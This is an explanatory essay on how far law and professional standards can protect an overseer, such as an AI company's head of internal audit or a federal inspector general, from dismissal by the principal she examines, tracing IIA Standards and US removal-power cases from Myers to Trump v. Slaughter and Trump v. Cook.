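# Legal limits on shielding an overseer from the principal it oversees

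## What it means to shield an overseer from removal

An overseer's job is to examine and report on an organisation's conduct from inside it, as inspectors general do in US federal agencies and heads of internal audit do in companies. She works for a principal, the person or body whose conduct she examines, such as a President, a chief executive or a board of directors. The principal can usually dismiss her. Legislatures, regulators and companies have tried to limit that power with legal devices such as rules that allow dismissal only for misconduct, require notice and reasons, or let an outsider block the decision.

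Suppose an AI company has promised the government that it will run certain safety controls on its most advanced models. Its head of audit (the "chief audit executive" in professional standards) finds logs and emails showing that the chief executive released a model after telling staff to switch off one of those controls. Her next step is to write a report on the chief executive, who can dismiss her before she finishes it.

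The case is hypothetical, but companies have made promises of this kind. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and they aim to hold a first compliance review by a board committee by the end of January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and although President Trump called it "morally binding", the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball,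 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four layers don't specify who may dismiss members of the internal team. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI's latest firings had already exposed the risk of such self-policing.

### Who has power over a head of audit

Stockholders own a company's shares and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board has final authority over the company's business. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company from day to day. State corporate law and the company's bylaws (its internal rules) give the board the power to dismiss officers.

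Different people can appoint the head of audit, supervise her, set her pay and dismiss her. In a company that has never considered the matter, the chief executive probably does all four, as with any other senior employee. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international standard-setter, recommends dividing these powers. Under its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board approves her hiring and removal. Her appraisal and pay stay largely with management, which should ask the board for its views, and the IIA considers it leading practice for her to report to the chief executive on administrative matters. So even at a company that follows all of this advice, the chief executive in the example is her day-to-day boss and has considerable influence over her bonus.

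Dismissal matters more than the other ways a principal can put pressure on an overseer. An auditor whose bonus or staff has been cut can still open files and ask the directors for a private meeting. Dismissal ends her access to the records, the staff and the directors at once, and it lets the principal pick her successor. The power to dismiss can also affect her work without being used. If she expects to lose her job over a finding, she may soften it, which leaves no dismissal to challenge and no record that anything happened.

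Protecting an overseer from removal does not by itself make her effective. The IIA's examples of impaired independence include managers who withhold records, managers who press auditors to change their findings, and budgets too small for the work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior management can capture internal audit, which is harder to see than these. Management has no need to dismiss an auditor who has come to share its views. A rule that stops a chief executive from removing a good auditor will also slow the removal of one who is lazy, careless with confidential material, or often wrong.

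An inspector general is the US government's closest equivalent to a head of audit. Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, which they audit and investigate, and report to both the agency head and Congress. The President can remove those at the largest agencies. Presidential control over federal officials generally grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from removal. American courts have argued about such removals for a century, so the government cases are useful for learning how protections work and when they fail, even for a reader who cares only about companies.

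### Five questions to ask of any protection

The same five questions apply to each of these devices, even ones as different on paper as a statute on inspectors general and a clause in an employment contract.

1. Who decides? It may be the chief executive, the full board, the audit committee (a group of directors, usually independent of management, that supervises the company's accounts and audits), or someone outside the company.
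2. On what grounds? Removal at will means dismissal for any reason or none. For-cause protection allows dismissal only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or misconduct.
3. By what procedure? The rule may call for advance notice, written reasons, a hearing, or a supermajority, meaning a larger share of the votes than a bare majority. None of these forbids a dismissal. They slow it down and make it visible.
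4. With whose consent? A consent right is a power to block a decision that someone else wants to make. Its worth depends on how far the holder is free of the principal.
5. What can a court do afterwards? It may order reinstatement, which puts the overseer back in the job, or award money, or have no power to do either.

A legal protection can be strong in one respect and useless in another. A head of audit has very little protection if her contract allows dismissal only for misconduct but the chief executive judges what counts as misconduct. If a court that later finds her dismissal unlawful can award only lost salary, a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can easily afford to dismiss her.

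### What internal auditors do

The IIA defines internal auditing as an independent and objective service of assurance and advice. "Assurance" means a statement that gives someone good reason for confidence, for instance that a safety control written into policy exists and works in practice. The board needs such statements because most of what directors know about the company comes from the managers they supervise. In the IIA's Three Lines Model, the staff who build and run a product manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

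Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced AI models need an internal audit function. Auditors could identify risk management practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate understanding of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He grants that auditing adds friction and that its value depends on how well individual auditors can spot bad practices.

External auditors, who come from an outside firm, can also bring the board independent information. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) considers the objection that they make internal auditors unnecessary, and concludes that a company should use them to complement internal auditors, not replace them. The two are harder to distinguish than they sound, because outsiders can also do internal audit work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out three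 ways to staff it: an in-house team, an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, or a contract with an outside provider for the whole function. With a full contract, "dismissal" would mean ending or not renewing the agreement, which attracts less attention than firing someone. The same paper calls internal audit a management function that reports directly to the board. The difficulty with this arrangement is that the head of audit is an employee whose job is to check her employer.

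### The IIA's rule on appointment and removal

The IIA issued its current Standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect on 9 January 2025 (*Complete Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2024). Under Standard 7.1, on organisational independence, the board's role is to "Authorize the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive." The matching line for senior management gives executives only input on both decisions.

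The IIA's line about removal appears under the heading "Essential Conditions", which covers what boards and executives need to do for internal audit to work. The IIA keeps the word "must" for what it calls requirements, which are listed separately and apply to auditors, since the Standards govern auditors and not directors. People often paraphrase the line as a rule that the board "must" control the dismissal, which is slightly too strong.

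A board that declines to meet one of these conditions faces only mild consequences. The head of audit must explain, with examples, how the gap could harm her work, and should discuss alternatives that might achieve the same result. If all sides agree that the condition is unnecessary, she records the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. If she disagrees, she may conclude that her function cannot conform with the Standards. She should then document the board's reasons, share the document with the board and senior management, and make it available to an external quality assessor. An external assessment has to happen only once every five years. The head of audit therefore has to protest her own lack of protection, and if the chief executive has already dismissed her without asking the board, her successor has to do it.

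The drafting history also supports this. An earlier IIA standard, which *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces, suggested that a "dual-reporting relationship" could secure independence by giving the head of audit direct access to both senior management and the board. The 2023 consultation draft went further and listed appointing the head of audit among the board's responsibilities, as BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* recounts. Some commenters thought the draft stated its requirements for boards too directly, an objection common enough for the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024) to treat it as one of twelve major themes. In the final text, the board "authorizes" the appointment. The change may make little difference in practice, but it leaves room for a chief executive to choose the candidate, or propose the dismissal, and ask the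 directors to approve.

### Protection from management, but not from the board

Standard 7.1 does help the head of audit in the example, provided the company follows it. The chief executive cannot dismiss her without the directors' approval, which the minutes should record. By then the directors may well know what she found, and any who have read the logs and emails will find it awkward to vote for her dismissal. The IIA advises a head of audit to report unethical conduct by a senior manager to the board, and to go to the entire board if the concern involves its chairman. It also expects the board to meet her without executives present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. She should ordinarily tell senior management about such conversations, but not when they concern an executive's own impropriety.

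Standard 7.1 does not protect her, though, if the directors themselves want her gone. It settles only the first of the five questions, by leaving the decision to the board. It does not list permitted grounds or require notice, reasons or a special majority. Nobody outside the company has to consent, and a professional body cannot give a court the power to reinstate anyone. The directors might want her gone because they knew about the disabled control and approved of it, in which case the board is itself the principal whose conduct she has examined. Or they might trust the chief executive more than they trust her.

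The head of audit's protection also depends heavily on which directors decide. The IIA's definition of "board" covers both a full board of directors and an audit committee, so a company can conform by giving the decision to either. Chief executives often sit on the full board, and some lead it. At Meta, one of the six companies that signed the September accord, Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive. The decision is safer with an audit committee of independent directors, though its members are still directors of the company she is auditing. If an organisation has no governing body of any kind, "board" can mean the head of the organisation, and the head of audit would then depend for her job on the approval of the person she most needs protection from.

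All of this assumes that the Standards, which are professional rules and not law, apply to the company. Governance Authority's *International Professional Practices Framework*, an entry in an online compliance glossary, explains that their force depends on a company's policy, sector and jurisdiction, and on any regulation or stock-exchange listing rule that incorporates them. A company normally adopts them through an internal audit charter, a document that sets out the function's authority and reporting lines and commits it to the Standards. This document is separate from the company's legal charter, the certificate of incorporation, which normally takes both a board resolution and a stockholder vote to amend. The board alone approves the internal audit charter, so unless some other rule prevents it, the same directors can rewrite it at their next meeting, including the part about who may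 remove the head of audit, though they cannot rewrite a rule that a regulator has imposed.

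## The President's power to remove officials, from Myers to Slaughter

The rules that protect federal officials from the President are statutes, so he cannot rewrite them the way a company's directors can rewrite the internal audit charter that protects their head of audit. He can argue in court that Congress had no power to pass those statutes. Presidents have made that argument for a hundred years, and the Supreme Court accepted most of it in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

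The only method of removing officials that the Constitution mentions is impeachment, by which Congress can remove an official for serious misconduct. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President, obliges him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and lets him appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent. Any other rule about removal has to be inferred, and the justices have drawn different inferences at different times.

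### A postmaster and the Senate's veto

Frank Myers became postmaster of Portland, Oregon, in July 1917, for a term of four years. Under an 1876 statute, the President could remove a postmaster of his rank only with the Senate's consent. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed him in February 1920 without asking the Senate, for reasons now unknown. Myers protested until his term ran out, took no other work, and sued for $8,838.71 in unpaid salary. He died before the case ended, and the administrator of his estate continued it.

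In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against Myers's widow and held the Senate's veto over dismissals unconstitutional. Chief Justice Taft, himself a former President, reasoned that a President can't execute the laws alone, so he works through subordinates and must be able to remove those he can no longer answer for. Taft also argued that a veto over dismissals is worse than a veto over appointments. If the Senate rejects a nominee, the President has plenty of other candidates. If it blocks a dismissal, he is stuck with someone he distrusts, and he probably knows that person's failings better than the senators do. The same objection applies to almost any outsider's right to block a dismissal, in companies as well as governments.

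Taft's opinion also discusses officials who decide cases after a hearing, although he didn't need to address them to decide a postmaster's case. He accepted that the President cannot properly influence such a decision, but said that the President may treat it as a reason to remove the official once it has been made. Applied to an auditor, this would mean that the President may not tell her what to find but may dismiss her for her findings. It is hard to see how the bar on influence could protect her judgment if she knows she can be dismissed for what she concludes.

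Taft's historical argument relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress over creating a Department of Foreign Affairs. James Madison's bill made the department's secretary "removable" by the President. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to any removal. Others thought Congress could choose who held the power, and Madison's side thought the Constitution had already given it to the President. To avoid implying that Congress was granting the power, the House replaced that wording with a clause about what would happen to the department's papers "whenever" the President removed the secretary. The House passed the bill by 29 votes to 22. The Senate split 10 to 10 over the clause, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie in its favour. Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789, and they still disagree about what Congress decided.

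### Humphrey's Executor, a claim for four months' pay

William Humphrey was a conservative Republican on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the five-member agency that polices unfair business practices. Commissioners served seven-year terms, and the statute let the President remove one for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In July 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign. He had no complaint about Humphrey's work but wanted "personnel of my own selection". Humphrey refused, and on 7 October Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause.

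Until he died on 14 February 1934, Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner. A Court of Claims record shows that his executor filed suit that April. The executor sought Humphrey's salary for the months between his dismissal and his death, which came to roughly $3,500 at $10,000 a year.

The estate won unanimously at the Supreme Court in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The justices first had to decide whether a list of permitted grounds for removal rules out all others. In 1903 the Court had held that it did not, in the case of a customs appraiser whose statute listed the same three grounds. He had no fixed term, so the opposite reading would have given him a job for life. Congress later added "and no other" cause to the appraisers' statute. Humphrey's statute lacked those words, but it set a seven-year term, and the justices concluded that Congress meant commissioners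 to serve it out unless one of the listed grounds applied.

The Supreme Court then had to decide whether Congress could constitutionally do this. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, limited *Myers* to "purely executive officers". In his account, FTC commissioners filled in the details of Congress's ban on unfair competition, heard cases under it, investigated companies and reported to Congress, and advised judges on antitrust remedies. He called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commissioners exercised no part of the President's executive power. Congress could therefore protect them, and Sutherland thought it had good reason to, because someone who holds office at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence against the latter's will."

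This is still the best short argument for protecting an overseer. The justices who overruled the case in 2026 objected to the independence itself and didn't deny that removal at will reduces it.

Humphrey had died before the Court decided *Humphrey's Executor*, so the decision only cleared the way for his heirs to collect his pay. Myers's case and the next major one, in 1958, were also claims for pay, and none of the three returned anyone to office. The rule from *Humphrey's Executor* restrained later Presidents mostly because they complied with it, and disputes were rare for decades.

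### A shrinking exception, 1958 to 2021

The exception was at its widest in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). Myron Wiener sat on the War Claims Commission, which compensated American prisoners of war and civilian internees from the Second World War. President Dwight Eisenhower removed him to appoint his own choice. The statute didn't mention removal, but a unanimous Court inferred a limit on it. Congress had asked the commissioners to judge claims on their merits, and the justices thought the commissioners couldn't do so freely under threat of dismissal.

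*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a body, known as the PCAOB, that oversees and inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appointed the Board's members and could remove them only for good cause. The justices assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause, though no statute says so, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in 2026. Under both rules, the President could not remove a Board member who performed badly, and could remove commissioners for keeping that member only if their inaction amounted to misconduct. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck down the members' protection but left the Board in place, so the SEC could now remove members at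 will.

*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned the sole director of an agency that regulates lenders. By statute, the President could remove the director only on the three grounds from Humphrey's case. The Court held that Congress could not give this protection to one person in charge of a whole agency, but it kept two exceptions to the President's power to remove officials at will. One covered expert commissions with several members, like the FTC, and the other covered some inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a principal officer such as an agency head. In the part of his opinion on remedies, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the Bureau into a multimember agency.

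*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the ruling to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court struck down the director's protection even though the statute allowed removal "for cause" and the agency had narrower powers than the Bureau. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, notes that the Court did not fully overturn *Humphrey's Executor* in either case.

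None of these last three cases arose from a dismissal. An accounting firm under inspection challenged the PCAOB, a law firm under investigation challenged the Bureau, and shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac brought *Collins*. An official can therefore lose her protection from removal even when the President does not want to dismiss her, because the businesses she regulates have their own reasons to challenge it.

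### The stay orders of 2025

In early 2025 President Donald Trump began dismissing members of multimember agencies without citing any of the grounds for removal in the agencies' statutes. *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law, and district judges reinstated several of them. The administration then asked the Supreme Court for stays, orders that suspend a lower court's ruling while an appeal continues.

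In 2025 the Supreme Court granted the administration's emergency requests to let removals take effect while the lawsuits continued. In May, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it allowed the removal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The majority thought the government would probably show that both boards exercised considerable executive power. It also thought that letting a removed official keep using that power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly removed official out. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court treated *Wilcox* as settling the same question for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In September it stayed the order protecting Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and agreed to hear her case before the appeals court had decided it.

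These officials had the support of a statute and a Supreme Court precedent, but they still could not do their jobs while their cases were pending. That made their legal protection much less useful. When the Supreme Court later overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, Roberts cited disagreement among lower-court judges as a sign that nobody knew how to apply it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, attributed the recent confusion to the stay orders.

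### The argument in Trump v. Slaughter

Trump had himself nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018. He dismissed her in March 2025 together with Alvaro Bedoya, the other remaining Democrat on the FTC. He did not allege neglect or misconduct, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her office back, not just her salary, and won in the district court. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The reasoning in Roberts's opinion can be set out in steps:

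1. The Constitution gives the whole executive power to one person, the President.
2. One person cannot execute all the laws, so officers help him. The power they use is his and not their own.
3. The voters hold him responsible for how his officers use it.
4. He can be responsible for them only if he controls them, and he controls them only if he can remove them at will.
5. Congress therefore may not restrict his removal of officers who exercise executive power.
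6. FTC commissioners exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss Slaughter without cause.

Much of the support for the early steps comes from the 1780s. Most states then had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the Constitution's framers had seen how badly this worked. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging ratification, that when several people share executive power, the public can't tell whom to blame. Roberts bases the accountability argument on this, reasoning that people know whom to fire when one person is in charge.

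Step 4 is the most important step in the argument and the easiest to doubt. A for-cause rule already lets a President remove an official who neglects her duties or breaks the law. It stops him from removing one who does the job lawfully but in a way he dislikes. Roberts answers that such an official would be using the President's power against his wishes. That answer works only if the discretion belongs to the President, as step 2 assumes, and not to the official to whom Congress gave it.

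The accountability argument is also weaker when the subordinate is an overseer. Roberts quotes Hamilton's view that the people have two great securities against the misuse of power, the restraint of public opinion and the opportunity to discover the misconduct of those they trust. Voters cannot blame a President for conduct they never learn about, so letting him dismiss the person whose job is to uncover it may reduce their control over him even as it increases his control over his subordinates. The majority did not have to address this problem, because the FTC examines private businesses and not the President.

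For step 6, the Supreme Court pointed to three things the FTC does:

- It makes binding rules, for instance on which business practices count as "unfair or deceptive".
- It decides cases against companies in-house, and its orders can carry financial penalties.
- It files lawsuits for the United States, including one that ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

Roberts treated each of these as executive. That left little of Sutherland's claim that the commissioners exercised no executive power, which the Court had already disowned in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Roberts wrote. Congress may still protect officials who exercise no executive power.

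### What the text and the First Congress settled

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered the Supreme Court's majority by first arguing from the Constitution's text. It mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, a power it gives to Congress. Congress also creates the offices, and the Senate helps fill them. The President must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but she saw no reason to read an unlimited removal power into that duty. Even the English Crown lacked such a power, since Parliament often restricted the removal of royal officers.

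Roberts replied that people in the 1780s understood executive power to include removal. He cited Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1780 that the removal power was inherent in the executive, and said he would expect the framers to have written down a different rule if they had wanted one. The dissent has the better evidence on this point. Jefferson's remark shows who held the power by default, but not that a legislature couldn't limit it. Sotomayor also noted that Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, two scholars Roberts cites in support, accept that acts of Parliament could override the default.

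The Decision of 1789 is harder to judge. According to Sotomayor, the House debated whether the Senate had a say in removals but never voted on whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. She quotes an earlier article by Prakash that reaches the same conclusion. Roberts thought this distinction made no difference, because if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon. He could also quote Madison, who told the House that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power. That is strong evidence of Madison's view but weaker evidence of the views of the 29 members who voted for the bill.

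Later examples point both ways. The five members of the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt, included the Chief Justice and the Vice President, whom the President could not dismiss from their main posts. Roberts replied that the President could still have removed them from the commission, and Sotomayor answered that no President ever did. Senator Daniel Webster argued in 1835 that Congress could regulate how long officials served and on what grounds they lost office, but by 1850 he was calling the President's power of removal settled. The record does not seem clear enough to support a rule as absolute as the majority's, though it shows that Congress rarely restricted the grounds for removal before 1887.

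### The Comptroller of the Treasury

The First Congress also created an auditor, the Comptroller of the Treasury, who reviewed the government's accounts, certified the balances, and countersigned the Treasury Secretary's orders to pay out money. The Comptroller's job was much closer to that of a head of audit than an FTC commissioner's job is. Madison discussed the Comptroller's tenure in 1789.

Madison told the House that the Comptroller's duties were partly judicial and that there might be "strong reasons" why such an officer should not serve at the executive's pleasure. Sotomayor quoted this to show that even Madison accepted limits on removal. The Supreme Court had paraphrased his view in *Humphrey's Executor* to make the same point. Roberts, writing for the Court in 2026, quoted what Madison actually proposed, which was a term of years, "unless sooner removed by the President". That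 wording would have allowed the President to dismiss the Comptroller at any time during the term.

Both quotations are accurate, and they are consistent. Madison worried about an auditor who answered only to the President. He explained that under his proposal the Comptroller would depend on both the President, who could still remove him, and the Senate, which would have to approve him again for every new term. Roberts is therefore right about what the proposal would have done, and Sotomayor is right that Madison thought an auditor needed different treatment from a cabinet secretary. Madison later dropped the idea, and Congress gave the Comptroller no fixed term, so the proposal is evidence of one man's thinking and not of a decision by Congress.

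The arrangement would have done little to protect the Comptroller from retaliation, because the President could have removed him as soon as he found something embarrassing. It would have worked better against collusion, because a Comptroller who overlooked the administration's misconduct would have had to face the Senate at the end of his term. Retaliation and collusion can each make an overseer fail, and they call for different remedies.

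In practice the Comptroller seems to have had some independence anyway. Sotomayor quotes an 1808 letter in which President Jefferson disclaimed any right to interfere with the Comptroller's work. Jefferson wrote that the Comptroller would no more take a direction from him than a Supreme Court judge would. This resembles Taft's later distinction between dictating a decision and dismissing the person who made it. No statute, however, stopped a President from replacing the Comptroller.

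### Reliance on the old rule

Courts are usually slower to overrule a precedent that people have relied on, and Sotomayor argued that few had been relied on more than *Humphrey's Executor*. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board to give the Board's members the same protection from removal. Dozens of agencies followed. She added that other safeguards depend on this one. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, but a President who can dismiss commissioners at will can remove the other party's members. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Supreme Court ruled.

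Roberts did not dispute that Congress had relied on the old rule, but he gave that reliance no weight because, he reasoned, one branch of government cannot acquire another's power by exercising it for a long time. He also questioned whether the agencies had ever been independent, arguing that officials whom the President cannot remove tend to become more responsive to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor, that makes a similar point.

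An overseer protected from one principal may well come under the influence of another, and anyone designing such a protection should ask who that will be. Still, Congress could influence a commissioner only through budgets, hearings, new legislation or impeachment, all of which are slower and less personal than a letter of dismissal.

Sotomayor objected more broadly that the majority valued accountability to the President above everything else. In her view, stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and Congress had struck a reasonable balance. Even under the old rule, the President chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could remove a commissioner who neglected her duties. Roberts thought this kind of balancing would place no limit on Congress. If Congress needed only a reasonable case for independence, he wrote, it could take over the Environmental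 Protection Agency and most of the Department of Justice on the same grounds.

### Justice Gorsuch's warning

Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the consequences of the Supreme Court's decision. Besides enforcing laws, independent agencies make rules with the force of law and judge disputes. Congress may have given them these additional powers only because it believed the President would not control them, but after the decision he does. Gorsuch wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

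Congress could in theory take back the powers it granted by simple majorities, but a President who wants to keep them can veto the repeal, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In his concurrence, Gorsuch would rather have the courts do more to enforce the limits on how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies. Removing an official's protection puts her back under her principal's control, and it also gives the principal whatever powers others gave her on the understanding that she was independent.

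### The limits that the Court left open

Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power because he thought the FTC fell well inside them. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may protect from removal the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. It also left room for functions that the government has traditionally handled outside the executive branch, citing the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as its example. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court ruled the same day against the administration's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor.

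Sotomayor found these exceptions hard to reconcile with the rule. If an FTC commissioner uses executive power when she decides a case in-house, it isn't obvious why a Tax Court judge does not. Sotomayor was also troubled that the majority did not address inferior officers or ordinary civil servants. Many of them exercise some executive power, and Roberts approvingly quoted Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the President down to "the lowest officers". At oral argument the government accepted that its reasoning also applied to inferior officers. Roberts replied only that the Court would not "determine the fate of officials not before us". Judges normally proceed this way, but it gives those officials little reassurance.

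The most important uncertainty for overseers is whether Congress can limit the President's power to remove officials who investigate and report but cannot make rules, decide cases or sue. The Supreme Court, in the part of the opinion about its limits, contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part, though it still had five votes. A few pages earlier, however, Roberts had described the FTC's investigative and prosecutorial powers alike as quintessentially executive. That passage concerned an agency that investigates private businesses and can then take them to court. An official who audits the government itself and can only report her findings could plausibly rely on the later passage, while a President who wanted to dismiss her would cite the earlier one.

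## Federal officials who can still be protected

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still protect a federal official from the President in three situations. It can protect her if her agency continues a tradition of independence that dates from the founding, as the Federal Reserve does, though very few officials can claim this. It can also protect her if she is an inferior officer, who must work under the supervision of someone the President can dismiss. Finally, it can protect her if she works for Congress, outside the executive branch, but then she may not carry out the laws.

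### The accusation against Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors, who help set interest rates. They serve 14-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". President Joe Biden appointed Lisa Cook in 2022, and her current term runs until January 2038.

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Pulte's own post had lost its protection from removal in *Collins v. Yellen*. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, Cook had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, and five days after Pulte's post he sent Cook a letter of dismissal. No President had dismissed a governor before.

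Cook sued. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, an appeals court declined to suspend the order, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. The Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh was the only other justice in both majorities.

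### What "for cause" requires

The administration argued that no court could review the President's view of what counts as cause, that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that a court could not keep her in office during the lawsuit. Roberts thought that accepting any one of these arguments would turn for-cause protection into removal at will. For example, if the President alone judges what "cause" means, even a narrow definition would not limit his power to remove a governor.

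Roberts rejected both sides' definitions of cause for dismissal. Cook had argued for a short list taken from other statutes: inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance in office, or ineligibility for the post. That list would have excluded anything she did before taking office. Roberts looked instead to older court decisions on what "cause" meant for public officials. He said judges should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, mainly to decide whether it shows that she is unfit for the job or the President simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. He called this a substantial threshold but based it on the Federal Reserve's unusual role, so another official whose statute also says "for cause" might get less protection.

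Roberts did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would meet the test. He also did not exclude conduct from before she took office, which leaves a gap in protection for overseers generally. A principal who dislikes an overseer's findings can search her past for other grounds to remove her. Roberts acknowledged this risk, writing that a governor who knew any old misstep could become a pretext would think about it when deciding how to vote.

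Cook won on procedure. In 1901 and 1903, the Supreme Court had described notice and a hearing as essential before removing an officer who serves for a fixed period. The 1903 decision concerned the customs appraiser with no fixed term. Roberts concluded that Congress legislated with those decisions as background when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The President therefore had to explain the evidence to Cook, give her some way to respond and set a deadline for her response. A social media post telling her to resign did none of these. He did not have to give her a trial or even a meeting, since an exchange of documents could be enough, and Roberts did not require a neutral person to hear her answer.

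The ruling on what courts can do may matter more to other officials. In 2025 the justices had let removals from several agencies take effect while the lawsuits continued, and Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in Cook's case, thought a court could award a governor at most back pay. Roberts relied on a nineteenth-century distinction. Some courts then could not finally decide who was entitled to an office, but they could protect the person occupying it until another court did. Without that power, he reasoned, a President could keep a governor out for years without adequate cause. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats this as a clarification for removal cases in general. But an official still has to show that she will probably win, and after *Slaughter* most heads of agencies can't.

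### The First and Second Banks

Thomas challenged the constitutionality of Cook's protection in his dissent, though the administration had not. Roberts answered him with a history of American central banking.

The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton insisted on this because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would destroy the Bank's credit. Congress let the Bank's charter lapse in 1811, regretted it after a financial crisis, and chartered the Second Bank in 1816. The President appointed and could remove five of that bank's 25 directors, and the stockholders chose the rest. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend its charter in 1832. The Federal Reserve followed eight decades and several banking panics later. Roberts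 held that it keeps the earlier banks' principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

Thomas rejected the comparison in his dissent. He wrote that the two early banks provided banking services to the government and had no power over anyone else, whereas the Federal Reserve Board was a new kind of federal agency. He said its designers admired the German central bank and ridiculed the American tradition they were supposedly continuing. Roberts replied that the early banks had acted as a watchdog over state banks, and that the Constitution does not freeze institutions in their original form.

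The historical differences seem larger than Roberts acknowledged. Private stockholders chose most or all of the early banks' directors, whereas the President nominates every Federal Reserve governor. The Board also regulates private businesses, as the FTC does. The Board resembles the early banks mainly in its purpose, and Roberts limited the exception accordingly. In a footnote, he warned that the Court was not approving any future grant of regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

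### Justice Barrett's objection

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, found the two decisions hard to reconcile. Under *Slaughter*, any agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, and the President must control it completely. The Federal Reserve carries out such instructions against banks. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's current powers are related to monetary policy and, if not, whether the unrelated powers survive merely because they already exist. The majority did not answer, and it left open whether history might support further exceptions.

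She objected that the majority had settled an enormous question in a few paragraphs when neither side had briefed it, but she did not say that the protection was unconstitutional. Only Thomas would have held that the President could remove governors at will. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, similarly objected that the Supreme Court should have ruled briefly in the autumn of 2025 on the two issues the district judge had decided. Kavanaugh replied that after *Slaughter* the justices had to say whether the Federal Reserve was still independent, because even temporary doubt could unsettle the economy. That is a good reason to answer quickly, but it doesn't make the answer consistent with *Slaughter*.

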